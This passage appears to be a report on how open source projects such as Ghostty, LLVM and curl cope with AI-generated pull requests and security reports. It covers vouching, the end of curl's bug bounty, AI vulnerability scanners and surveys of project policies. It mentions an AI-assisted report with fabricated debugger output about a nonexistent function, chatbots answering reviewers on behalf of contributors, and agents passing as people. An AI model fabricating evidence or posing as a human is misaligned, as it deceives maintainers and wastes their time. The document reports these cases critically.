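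In February, Ghostty took a third step and began deciding in advance who could submit pull requests. Under its contributing guide, first-time contributors must open a short discussion, written themselves without AI, describing what they want to change and why. A maintainer who approves replies "!vouch", and the contributor can then open pull requests without asking again. A bot closes pull requests from anyone without a vouch. People who had contributed before the system began had to apply too.

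Hashimoto released the software behind this for other projects to use. *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) keeps its list in a plain text file, with one username per line. A minus sign marks somebody the project has denounced, and a reason may follow. An invented list with one approved and one blocked person would look like this:

```
github:newcomer
-github:spammer Submitted AI slop
```

When somebody opens a pull request, the software checks whether they are vouched for, denounced or unknown. Ghostty turns away anyone who is denounced or unknown. A more lenient project can block only the people it has denounced. Maintainers with permission to change the code don't need a vouch, and Ghostty's AI policy also exempts maintainers from its other rules on AI.

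Ghostty's contributing guide and AI policy differ on who gets denounced. Theguide limits it to people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work, while the AI policy applies it to anyone whose bad contributions are clearly AI-generated, without mentioning repetition. Bots then close everything a denounced person posts to the project, so anyone disputing the decision has to reach the maintainers another way. The list of denounced people is public, and other projects can set Vouch to follow it.

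Sharing lists could save a trusted contributor from applying to each project separately, but it also spreads mistakes. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by the developer rosslazer, combines projects' lists into a score for each person and gives more weight to popular projects. Projects could then approve contributors automatically by score, but a maintainer who vouched for someone to fix one small bug in Ghostty may not have meant to recommend them to every other project.

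### Can reviewers recognise understanding?

A contributor who does not understand a patch can paste the reviewer's questions about it into a chatbot and post its replies. LLVM's developers discussed this before they adopted the rule, and one described a colleague's frustration with a project where contributors did it. LLVM's policy discourages the practice because it "doesn't help anyone grow", but includes no way to detect it.

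Robles and German describe the problem as the loss of a signal, because AI can now write the explanation and the replies to reviewers as well as the patch and its tests.

Let *u* be the share of contributors who understand their patches, *a* the share of those who answer questions well, and *b* the share of the others who also answer well. Among people who give good answers, the share who understand their work is

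*ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*).

As an invented example, suppose half of all contributors understand their patches, and 95% of those answer a reviewer's questions well. If 20% of the others can bluff, 83% of the people who give good answers understand their work. If AI raises the bluffers' success rate to 80%, that figure falls to 54%, so a good answer tells the reviewer little beyond the 50% they started with. Nobody appears to have measured the real rates for code review.

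Reviewers still rely heavily on contributors' replies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. About four in five counted a response to feedback as a sign that a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request was credible, and nearly as many chose evidence of testing. Evidence of testing is more useful if reviewers can repeat the tests. LLVM gives the example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. The proof is equally valid whoever wrote the code, but it does not show that the contributor could fix the code later.

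LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, which one developer had suggested as a "litmus test" of understanding. Another complained that models produce "giant walls of text" where a person would write a few sentences. A long description may reveal a careless contributor, but a slightly more careful one can ask the model to be brief. Loop's *AI usage policy* lets maintainers put specific questions to contributors whose replies "do not feel human". Contributors can get around this in the same way, and it could also catch people who write stiffly in a second language. Software that judges how engaged a contributor is may not help either. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that if such tools use AI, people could fake the signals as easily as the contributions.

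Ghostty's contributors must be able to explain their changes without AI, although they may use it beforehand to learn how the code works. A maintainer could check this fairly well in a live conversation, but few pull requests would justify the time. When contributors explain their changes in writing, maintainers have to trust that they did so without AI. One LLVM developer said of the whole problem that no rule will help much if people lie about everything.

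A correct answer from a chatbot helps the reviewer as much as a human one would, but the reviewer has to check it, and a confident mistake can send them on what an LLVM developer called a "wild goose chase". The contributor's own understanding matters more after the merge, when something breaks and the maintainers need help. Reviewers can best judge this understanding by working with someone over several changes, which is a good reason for LLVM to start newcomers on small ones.

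### What vouching costs newcomers

A vouch is also weak evidence of understanding. The maintainer approves a short request before seeing any code, and a model can write a convincing request. The main benefit is that maintainers can turn someone away after reading a few sentences instead of a few thousand lines of code. The system also gives contributors something to lose, because they can't escape a ban at Ghostty just by opening a new account, which would need its own vouch.

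Most of the burden falls on newcomers. Someone who has fixed a small bug must now ask permission and wait, and if they haven't read the guide, a bot will close their first pull request. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them. They also cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that discourages casual contributors would lose little code at first, but it might lose some people who would have stayed.

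Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, argue that who gets in matters as well as how many. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so maintainers who decide whom to admit may end up with contributors, and eventually successors, who resemble them. The argument is plausible, but it is based on general research into social networks and includes no figures on whom Ghostty has admitted or refused. Ghostty asks applicants about their proposed change and does not require them to know a maintainer, which should reduce the bias.

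Ghostty's system, still in force in September 2026, is also less strict than some alternatives. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests, and OpenAI takes outside code for its Codex coding tool by invitation only. At Ghostty, a stranger can ask to join and then take on more work.

Projects without formal requirements for contributors may also be giving newcomers less help. When Rahman and colleagues asked how reviewing AI-assisted pull requests differed, 54 of the 195 people who gave substantive answers described a more direct or checklist-like tone with less teaching. One reviewer had stopped writing long educational comments on work that looked like unedited AI output, and now asked newcomers to show that they understood the change before helping them.

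## curl: false vulnerability reports and the end of paid rewards

A project that closes a pull request unread, as Ghostty's bot does, loses at most a useful change. Ignoring a security report is riskier, because attackers may find the same flaw if the report is right. This is a particular concern for curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

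From April 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The maintainers ended it because false reports, many of them AI slop, were taking up too much of their time. By that spring the slop had almost disappeared, but curl was receiving more reports than ever, and far more of them were true.

### Why somebody has to read every report

Reporters used HackerOne, a platform for submitting security flaws privately. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, put the rewards at roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium severity and almost $5,000 for high.

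Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team first confirms that a human has seen the report. The team then investigates the claim and explains any rejection. Terrible reports took only a few minutes to handle. Long, convincing ones took much more work, because the team might have to read up on a protocol, study the code, run the supposed attack and question the reporter before ruling out a flaw. Other work stopped in the meantime. Stenberg warned in 2024 that enough convincing but invalid reports could amount to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with requests.

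Pull requests had not caused curl the same trouble, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person needs to look at it. No such tests exist for a written argument that part of curl is dangerous.

### From one in seven to fewer than one in twenty

By October 2024, the bounty had brought in 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 were neither. When announcing the end of the bounty, Stenberg wrote that the share of vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% in 2025.

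When 15% of reports are real, the team reads about 7 reports on average for each vulnerability it finds. When fewer than 5% are real, it reads more than 20.

Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report took three or four of the team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each. At the low end, three people spent a combined hour and a half per report. At that rate, the team's reading time per real vulnerability rose from about 10 hours to more than 30. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one difficult report could take all of that time.

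Obvious slop accounts for little of the fall in the share of reports that were real. It made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025, when about 5% were real. Without it, just over 6% would have been real, still far below the old rate. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters and that they hid their use of it better. He also suggested that researchers might already have found most of the easy flaws, and complained about people who presented minor findings as critical.

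### A flaw in a function that did not exist

In May 2025 a reporter claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The exploit supposedly involved circular dependencies among streams, the separate transfers that share one HTTP/3 connection. The report described a test environment and included code to demonstrate the attack, along with output from GDB, a tool for inspecting running software.

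Stenberg described the report at FOSDEM, a large open source conference, in February 2026. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the function the reporter blamed did not exist in curl and that the GDB output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted "far too much time" on it. A search for the function's name would have shown within seconds that it did not exist, but reviewers do not normally start by checking whether the code in debugger output is real.

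Stenberg told the audience that AI-written reports tended to be too long, too polite and in perfect English, with a bulleted list in every section. Reporters often passed the team's questions to a chatbot and sent back its apologetic replies, as LLVM's developers feared contributors would do. These signs helped the team identify slop while careful researchers still wrote their own reports. By autumn 2026, every report curl received involved some use of AI, so the team could no longer use these signs to tell whether a report was false.

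### Declarations, bans and ridicule

The team first required reporters to declare on the submission form whether they had used AI. Stenberg said this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. A reporter hoping for $500 had an obvious reason to lie, unlike kernel contributors, who had little to lose by adding an Assisted-by line.

Bans did little to stop false reports because a banned reporter could open another account the next day. HackerOne also lowers reporters' reputation scores when a project rejects their reports as invalid, but a lower score matters only to people who intend to keep their accounts.

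Stenberg said public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The project warned that it would ban and ridicule people who submitted slop, and Stenberg kept a public list of the worst examples. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes one reporter who complained that the shaming had "ruined" their professional life. After a long conversation with them, Stenberg said it had been a useful reminder that these reporters are often ordinary people whom AI has misled. He still defended the practice, but ridicule deters only people with a reputation to protect, and many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms. It probably does the most harm to those who identified themselves.

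People repeatedly suggested charging a fee for each report. Stenberg objected that handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a fee would discourage some people with real findings.

### The end of the payments

On 14 January 2026, Stenberg proposed ending the bounty. In an email that month, he wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to twenty. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. ITPro reports that none of the twenty was a vulnerability, although Stenberg seems to have been referring only to the seven. Payments stopped on 31 January. By then, the bounty had uncovered 87 vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

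A notice that TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. The reasoning is easy to follow. If a report has a chance *q* of earning a reward *B*, it is worth sending whenever

*qB* > *t*,

where *t* is what the reporter's time is worth. The average reward up to October 2024 was $1,220. Someone with only a 1% chance of being right could therefore expect about $12 per report, which is a poor return on a day of research but an acceptable one on five minutes with a chatbot. AI lowered *t*, and the only part of this that curl controlled was *B*.

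The evidence that money caused curl's problem is mixed, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open source projects that paid rewards, including the Ruby programming language, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never paid for reports said it had seen a 600% increase. Rewards were evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a surge in reports. Stenberg also noted in 2025 that many senders of slop seemed to believe they were helping.

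Researchers still have a reason to report flaws to curl now that they are no longer paid. Each confirmed flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and researchers like to be credited with these. From February to June 2026, one reporter tried to get the catalogue's administrators to overrule curl and assign a CVE to a bug that the curl team considered harmless. The administrators asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with it.

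### What AI had already found

While the false reports were at their worst, other people were using AI to find real faults in curl. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, sent what Stenberg believes was the first accurate AI-assisted security report curl had received. The researcher Joshua Rogers then sent long lists of possible faults, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent others. *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) gives a total of 809 suspected issues and says the team confirmed and fixed roughly 120 of them (about 15%).

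Most of these were ordinary bugs, so the figure is not comparable with the bounty's 15%. The project's existing tools had missed them. For example, the analyser found that curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for controlling remote computers, failed to mark certain characters as data, so a server could mistake them for commands. It also found a comment that described a value as optional, although curl would crash without it. Stenberg also found many of the rejected issues useful.

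Rogers and Fort probably had access to better tools than most bounty hunters. They also worked with the maintainers over several weeks, whereas many hunters sent one alarming report and argued about it. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Rogers thought ending the payments was a great idea.

### What happened after the money stopped

On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". By the end of the month the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", but Stenberg did not know why. When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the people sending slop might not have found the new address.

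The move to GitHub turned out to be a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, gave the team no way to publish rejected ones, and offered no labels for marking slop. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

After the return to the old address, Stenberg noted on 20 March, in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, that obvious slop was still rarer than before the bounty ended. But reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, and the share that described real vulnerabilities recovered. Willison quotes Stenberg's remark of 3 April that the slop had given way to a "plain security report tsunami".

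| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% | More than 20 |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |

Better tools are a more convincing explanation for this recovery than the end of payments. Removing a reward could drive away careless reporters, but it gives nobody a reason to send twice as many reports, or better ones. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change at about the same time. The poll was informal, and people receiving many reports were the most likely to answer, but Bennée of QEMU also dates the rise in reports at that project to around March.

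Ending the payments may still have helped keep low-quality AI reports away. Google has also paused its open source bounty, and an ITPro headline quotes its complaint that automated submissions had risen and "the vast majority" were invalid. This suggests money can still attract bad reports even though good ones have become easier to produce. curl could test this by offering rewards again, but it has little reason to do so.

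### Scans with newer models

In April 2026 Anthropic held back general release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access used it to scan curl and sent the maintainers the results on 6 May. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

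*curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so Mythos was searching code with many of the easier bugs removed. A short list of findings may therefore reflect the state of curl more than the ability of the model. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in collaboration with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records that the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

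On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a far more serious flaw, found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. It was a use-after-free, in which curl kept using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could interrupt an upload at the right moment, fill that memory with its own data and make curl run it as code. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack would require so many conditions at once. It was still one of the worst in curl for years, and Stenberg praised both the report and its working demonstration. The discovery makes his May verdict look premature, at least about what Anthropic's tools could do by autumn.

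curl then enrolled in the service, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not faults at all, and one was backwards: the suggested fix would have created the very vulnerability it was supposed to remove. So 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing, but only one in nine was what the scanner had called it.

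The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that figure somewhat. Still, AI tools had become much better at finding faults than at judging how much they matter. They can usually supply a reproducer of the kind the Linux kernel project asks for, which saves the team a lot of work. But a reproducer cannot show whether any real program would use curl the way the reproducer does.

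### More true reports, and more work

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and wrote that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours. A true report takes longer to handle than a false one of the same quality, because after confirming the flaw, the team must fix it, work out which version introduced it, agree on its severity and publish an advisory.

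A rough calculation shows how quickly this work grew. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025, 5 of them real. With reports arriving twice as fast and 15% of them real, it would receive 200 over an equal period in 2026, 30 of them real. curl would have six times as many flaws to fix and announce, but reports that were not vulnerabilities would also rise, from 95 to 170.

Many of those 170 would still be useful, since about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs. That leaves 84 that described neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, compared with at most 95 in 2025 by the same calculation. Few of the 84 were made up like the HTTP/3 report. Some came from researchers who had misread the documentation, and others repeated what somebody else's AI had already found. So the team received many true reports as well as perhaps nearly as many useless ones as before, though it could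 probably dismiss a duplicate faster than a fake.

The valid reports do make curl safer. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as people had found through the bounty in nearly seven years. Aisle's engineers alone found 35 of the vulnerabilities published over the past year or so. If curl ignored AI-assisted reports, as some opponents of AI urge, it would leave flaws like these for attackers to find with the same tools.

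The maintainers have instead tried to control when reports arrive and who helps with them. In July, they accepted reports only from customers with paid support contracts. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) said that if there was an emergency, the team would "read about it in August". Only one report reached Stenberg's private inbox during the month, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attack resulting from it, but could not yet rule one out. The pause gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce the number of flaws waiting for them, and the 14 October release fixed 22.

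Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and only more serious ones privately on HackerOne. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, though Stenberg concedes that each report will take just as much work. The change puts users at risk because attackers can now read about these flaws before a corrected version is available. curl is accepting that risk because its volunteers cannot keep up with the reports.

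The higher standard for vulnerabilities may save more time. Stenberg wants to turn down reports about combinations of settings that no real program would use, because security teams around the world also have to look for copies of curl to update after every CVE. curl can't dismiss all low-severity flaws this way, because reporters can appeal and somebody else may then issue the CVE. But it can choose not to look for more of them, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part in Anthropic's scanning service if the findings stay as trivial as most of the first 45.

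## GitHub: what projects' policies say and how flagged pull requests are handled

Zig, Ghostty and curl are well known partly because their rules are unusual. Researchers have studied other projects on GitHub, where both the policies and the pull requests are public. They found that most projects with a written AI policy allow AI-assisted code on certain conditions. They know much less about whether contributors meet those conditions, or whether the policies save maintainers any work.

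### What the policies say

Hora and colleagues studied the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. (A repository holds a project's code and its history, and users star it to bookmark it.) They searched contribution guides, dedicated policy files and instruction files for AI coding tools, then read the matches. They found AI rules for contributors in 245 repositories, about one in eight. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including LLVM and Zig, for a total of 281.

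The percentages below therefore cover only projects with a written policy. The researchers found no policy for most of the popular projects, though some may keep their rules on a separate website.

Of the 281 policies, 76.2% permit AI in code, 7.1% encourage it and 14.9% forbid it. Only 15 policies (5.3%) forbid AI in every kind of contribution, as Zig's does. A high level of human involvement is required in 67.3% of policies, while 48.8% require disclosure of AI use and 43.4% hold the contributor accountable for the result. Three policies accept fully automated contributions.

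Projects are stricter about AI-written comments and discussions than about AI-written code. Of the policies, 27.8% forbid AI in communication, twice the share that permit it, and more than half do not mention it. The database project DuckDB warns that it may hide comments it believes AI wrote. Accepting generated code while refusing generated comments is consistent, because a project can test the code, but a reviewer who asks a question usually wants to know what the contributor was thinking.

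More than two-thirds of the policies give no guidance on using AI for bug and security reports. The rest are almost evenly split between permitting and forbidding it. The lack of guidance is a large gap, given how much of curl's and QEMU's recent work has come from such reports.

Of the policies that specify where to disclose AI use, most list the pull request description and about a quarter list the commit message. They most often call for a description of how the contributor used AI, and less often for the tool's name.

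Many policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work. The game engine Godot is more precise and presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but does not punish them for choosing wrongly between the last two.

The rules are also new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files from a set of 10,000 repositories and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half. They clearly explained only 31 of the 196 recorded changes, most often saying they wanted tighter quality controls or clearer disclosure rules. Three of the 31 changes restricted AI use further.

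### Why surveys disagree about bans

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) classifies 14 of 67 projects (20.9%) as prohibitionist. That is higher than the 14.9% of policies that forbid AI code in the larger study, but the researchers chose their projects differently. They found 37 with explicit AI rules among the 800 most-starred repositories, then followed links from those projects' discussions and policies to find 30 more. This method favors policies that other projects cite, and may overrepresent the strictest ones because maintainers writing their own rules have good reason to look at them. Yang and colleagues caution that their figures do not estimate how common each kind of policy is.

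They also grouped projects by how each project understood the problem, not just by whether it allowed AI. Forty projects accept AI-assisted work under special conditions such as disclosure. Of these, 43% also exclude AI from certain activities or types of submission, so the number of "bans" depends on whether partial ones count. Another 13 projects, including curl, apply the same standards whatever tools a contributor uses.

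RedMonk's survey is a directory that began with 32 organisations and grew to 70 as the analyst found more policies and readers sent in others. This is a good way to find policies, but it favours those that people have heard about. The directory also lists foundations alongside single projects, so one entry may cover hundreds of projects and another only one.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found 118 policies in the top 1,000 repositories, of which 78% allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Hora and colleagues take the later figure of 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive.

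That comparison is weak because the two studies used different categories. The earlier study counted Mastodon as discouraging AI because its policy said it did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, whereas the later one counted policies that forbid AI. The earlier study also classed 51% of policies as welcoming AI, while the later one found that only 7.1% encouraged it. Projects are very unlikely to have changed their policies that much in a few months. The later study also included instruction files for AI tools, which probably come from projects that already use such tools.

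Despite these differences, all the studies found that, even among projects with AI policies, only a minority refuse AI-generated code. None of them can show whether that minority is growing, because that would require applying the same definitions to the same projects at two different times.

### How projects respond to slop

Hora and colleagues also recorded what the policies say maintainers may do about AI slop. They found ten kinds of countermeasure, which appeared 188 times in total.

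| Countermeasure | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | The database rqlite may close slop without comment |
| Ban or block the contributor | 39 | Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans repeat offenders |
| Forbid autonomous agents | 26 | The code editor Zed refuses their contributions |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly AI-generated pull requests |
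| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | Docusaurus does so for significant changes |
| Give instructions to AI agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to stop |
| Label suspected AI submissions | 4 | Vitest labels them "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting outside pull requests | 3 | PocketBase accepts them only from collaborators |
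| Denounce the contributor publicly | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list |

These figures cover the countermeasures that policies provide for, some of which maintainers may rarely use. They also exclude projects that use a countermeasure without including it in a written policy, which is easy now that GitHub offers limits as a setting.

Closing pull requests and banning people make up more than two-thirds of the total. Both usually require a maintainer to look at the submission first, so they limit the time a bad one can waste but do not prevent it from arriving. The maintainers of Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript code, try to reduce that time by labeling pull requests that appear to come entirely from AI. A labeled pull request closes after three days unless a real person responds. A newcomer whom the maintainers have misjudged can keep it open with one comment, but so can an agent that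 writes convincingly enough to pass as a person.

llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, addresses the agents directly. Its contribution guide tells any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This costs the maintainers nothing, but it works only on agents that read the guide and obey it.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

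*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines what happens to individual submissions. Maintainers who reject slop often rename the pull request or label it, so the researchers searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular repositories for "slop" and similar terms such as "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

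The earliest flagged pull request dated from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed close to that level until the study's data ended in July. But two repositories accounted for almost 42% of the total. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five.

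Most of the flagged pull requests were small, with a median of one commit, two files changed and 33 lines added. A 2014 study of ordinary pull requests, long before AI coding tools, found the same medians for commits and files. A few enormous submissions raised the averages, and they may be the ones maintainers remember. A size limit would have stopped those but few of the others.

Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests also linked to an existing issue (a recorded bug or task). GitHub has considered letting projects require such a link before anyone can open a pull request. Most of them would have met that requirement, though they might have failed Ghostty's stricter rule about accepted issues.

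Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. Another 1,748 were closed without merging, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of these, and bots or the contributors who opened them closed the rest. The researchers read all the discussions except seven that had disappeared from GitHub, and recorded every reason that maintainers or bots gave.

The reasons for rejection ranged from things anyone could check to personal impressions. Maintainers rejected 76 pull requests as duplicates, 67 for lacking evidence that the change worked, and 42 because the project would no longer build. They said 141 broke the project's AI policy and 122 contained changes that made no sense. For 117, the only explanation was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave that reason for another 54. Some pull requests were rejected for more than one reason.

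Raskin and colleagues record no reason for 439 of the pull requests, about a quarter of their sample. This is the most common entry, but it does not support their conclusion that maintainers flagged or closed most of the pull requests without giving a reason. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. Maintainers in those two repositories gave no reason for nearly half of the flagged pull requests, compared with about one in ten elsewhere.

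The researchers suggest that maintainers who have handled many such submissions get tired of explaining. The difference between the two busiest repositories and the rest fits this, but maintainers may also have a policy of not replying or have explained themselves elsewhere.

Only 4.1% of the contributors whose pull requests were flagged protested. Some asked for the pull request to be reopened or denied using AI, and others insulted the maintainers. The protest rate is a poor measure of how many people maintainers wrongly accused. Someone who wrote the code without AI may decide that arguing is not worth the trouble, especially if nobody has told them what was wrong, and some of those who protested had probably used AI. Nobody checked independently how the contributors had written their code. The 173 false matches that the researchers removed were search errors, such as "slop" having another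 meaning, rather than mistaken accusations by maintainers.

New contributors are probably at the greatest risk of a wrong accusation. Maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 cases. Transformers also uses a bot that checks for new accounts and for people who have copied an unusually large number of repositories within a day. A new account is a reasonable warning sign when many spammers have one, but so does every genuine newcomer to GitHub. The desktop software framework Electron at least invites people to resubmit if they think its bot closed their pull request by mistake.

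The study found only pull requests that someone had described as AI slop, so it cannot establish how much GitHub receives. It would miss any that a project closed without comment or called spam instead. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their total as a minimum. Some of the rise may also come from maintainers adopting a fashionable term for pull requests they were already rejecting.

The sample is even less useful for judging AI-assisted code in general, since it leaves out everything that maintainers were happy to accept. The researchers compare the sample's merge rate of under 1% with almost 85% in the 2014 study. Maintainers rarely merge something they have called slop, so the difference mostly reflects how the researchers chose the sample.

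### How often contributors disclose AI use

Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These figures do not measure compliance with disclosure rules, because the study did not separate projects that required disclosure from those that did not. Click forbids AI-generated contributions altogether, so anyone who disclosed AI use there was admitting to breaking its rules.

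Maintainers may also flag disclosed and undisclosed work at different rates. Let *d* be the share of AI-assisted pull requests whose authors disclose AI use, and suppose that maintainers are *k* times as likely to flag an undisclosed one as a disclosed one. If AI helped with all the flagged pull requests, the share of them with a disclosure is

*d* / (*d* + *k*(1 − *d*)).

The study found this share was about 14%. If people who disclose AI use are more careful, so that undisclosed work is three times as likely to get the label as disclosed work, *d* would be about 33%. If disclosure instead draws suspicion and doubles the chance of getting the label, *d* would be about 8%.

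The Linux kernel's tag count had a different problem, since nobody knew how many untagged patches involved AI. To measure compliance properly, researchers would need a set of contributions known to be AI-assisted, including those that maintainers accepted, from projects that required disclosure. Yang and colleagues list this among the open questions.

Hora and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which analysed 385 AI policies and found more disclosure after projects adopted one. This suggests that policies make a difference, but it does not show that most contributors comply. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests that it suspects of undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose AI use, but someone who did not use AI may find that very hard to prove.

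### Measuring the flood without the label

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* compares activity in 2025 with a prediction of what it would have been if nothing had changed, so it doesn't depend on what maintainers call a submission. The prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to activity in 2023 and 2024. The study covers 294 widely used repositories that welcome newcomers, with more than 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025.

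The number of pull requests was 6.8% higher than predicted, or about 520 extra each week, fewer than two per repository. The overall share that maintainers merged fell by only about 1%. But among people who submitted just once to a repository, the merged share was 18% lower than predicted, falling from roughly half to about 40%.

One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests, so the figures only partly fit the common account of strangers flooding projects with low-quality AI-generated work. Almost all the rest came from people who had submitted more than once, a group that includes both regular developers working faster with AI and newcomers who sent a dozen pull requests in an afternoon. The lower merge rate for one-time contributors suggests that their work had become worse or that maintainers had become less patient with it, but the study's data cannot distinguish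 between these explanations.

The study also cannot establish that AI caused these changes, because it has no data on who used AI. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024 and found no significant effect on pull requests, so the pull request results are less likely to reflect an older trend. The same check did find an effect on issues, so the results for bug reports and other issues are less reliable. The data end in December 2025, just before the sharpest rise in flagged pull requests.

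Projects received an average of two extra pull requests a week, but the change varied widely between projects. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. But Raskin and colleagues found flagged slop in fewer than 1% of the repositories they searched. Maintainers who say they are overwhelmed may be right about their own projects, even if most other maintainers are coping.

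### Reviewers' time as a shared resource

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes slop as a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gets the full benefit of using it but bears only a small part of the harm. Here the resource is mainly reviewers' time, and contributors can overuse it even when they all mean well.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. These communities tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource and how much, ways to monitor use, and penalties that increased for repeat offenders. Baltes and colleagues turn Ostrom's principles into proposals for contributors, reviewers, companies that make AI tools, and others.

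The comparison helps explain why projects are limiting submissions as well as judging their quality. But most people in Ostrom's communities depended on the resource and would have to deal with each other again. Someone who sends one pull request and never returns has little reason to care whether the reviewers are exhausted. Projects may therefore have to rely more on outside enforcement than those communities did, and GitHub is the obvious body to provide it.

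Maintainers tend to prefer defences that take little effort. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* asked 229 open source practitioners which of 11 remedies they were likely to adopt. Stricter automated checks came first (73%), followed by closing submissions with obvious warning signs (71%) and checking that contributors understand their work (67%). Disclosure rules got 63%. Only 34% were likely to bring in more people to help sort submissions, although this would most directly increase the capacity to review them. According to the study, projects that shut out newcomers may run short of maintainers later.

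### GitHub's new controls

On 13 February 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people with permission to change the code. Turning them off suits projects that publish code but don't want contributions. Under the collaborators-only setting, anyone can still view and comment on pull requests.

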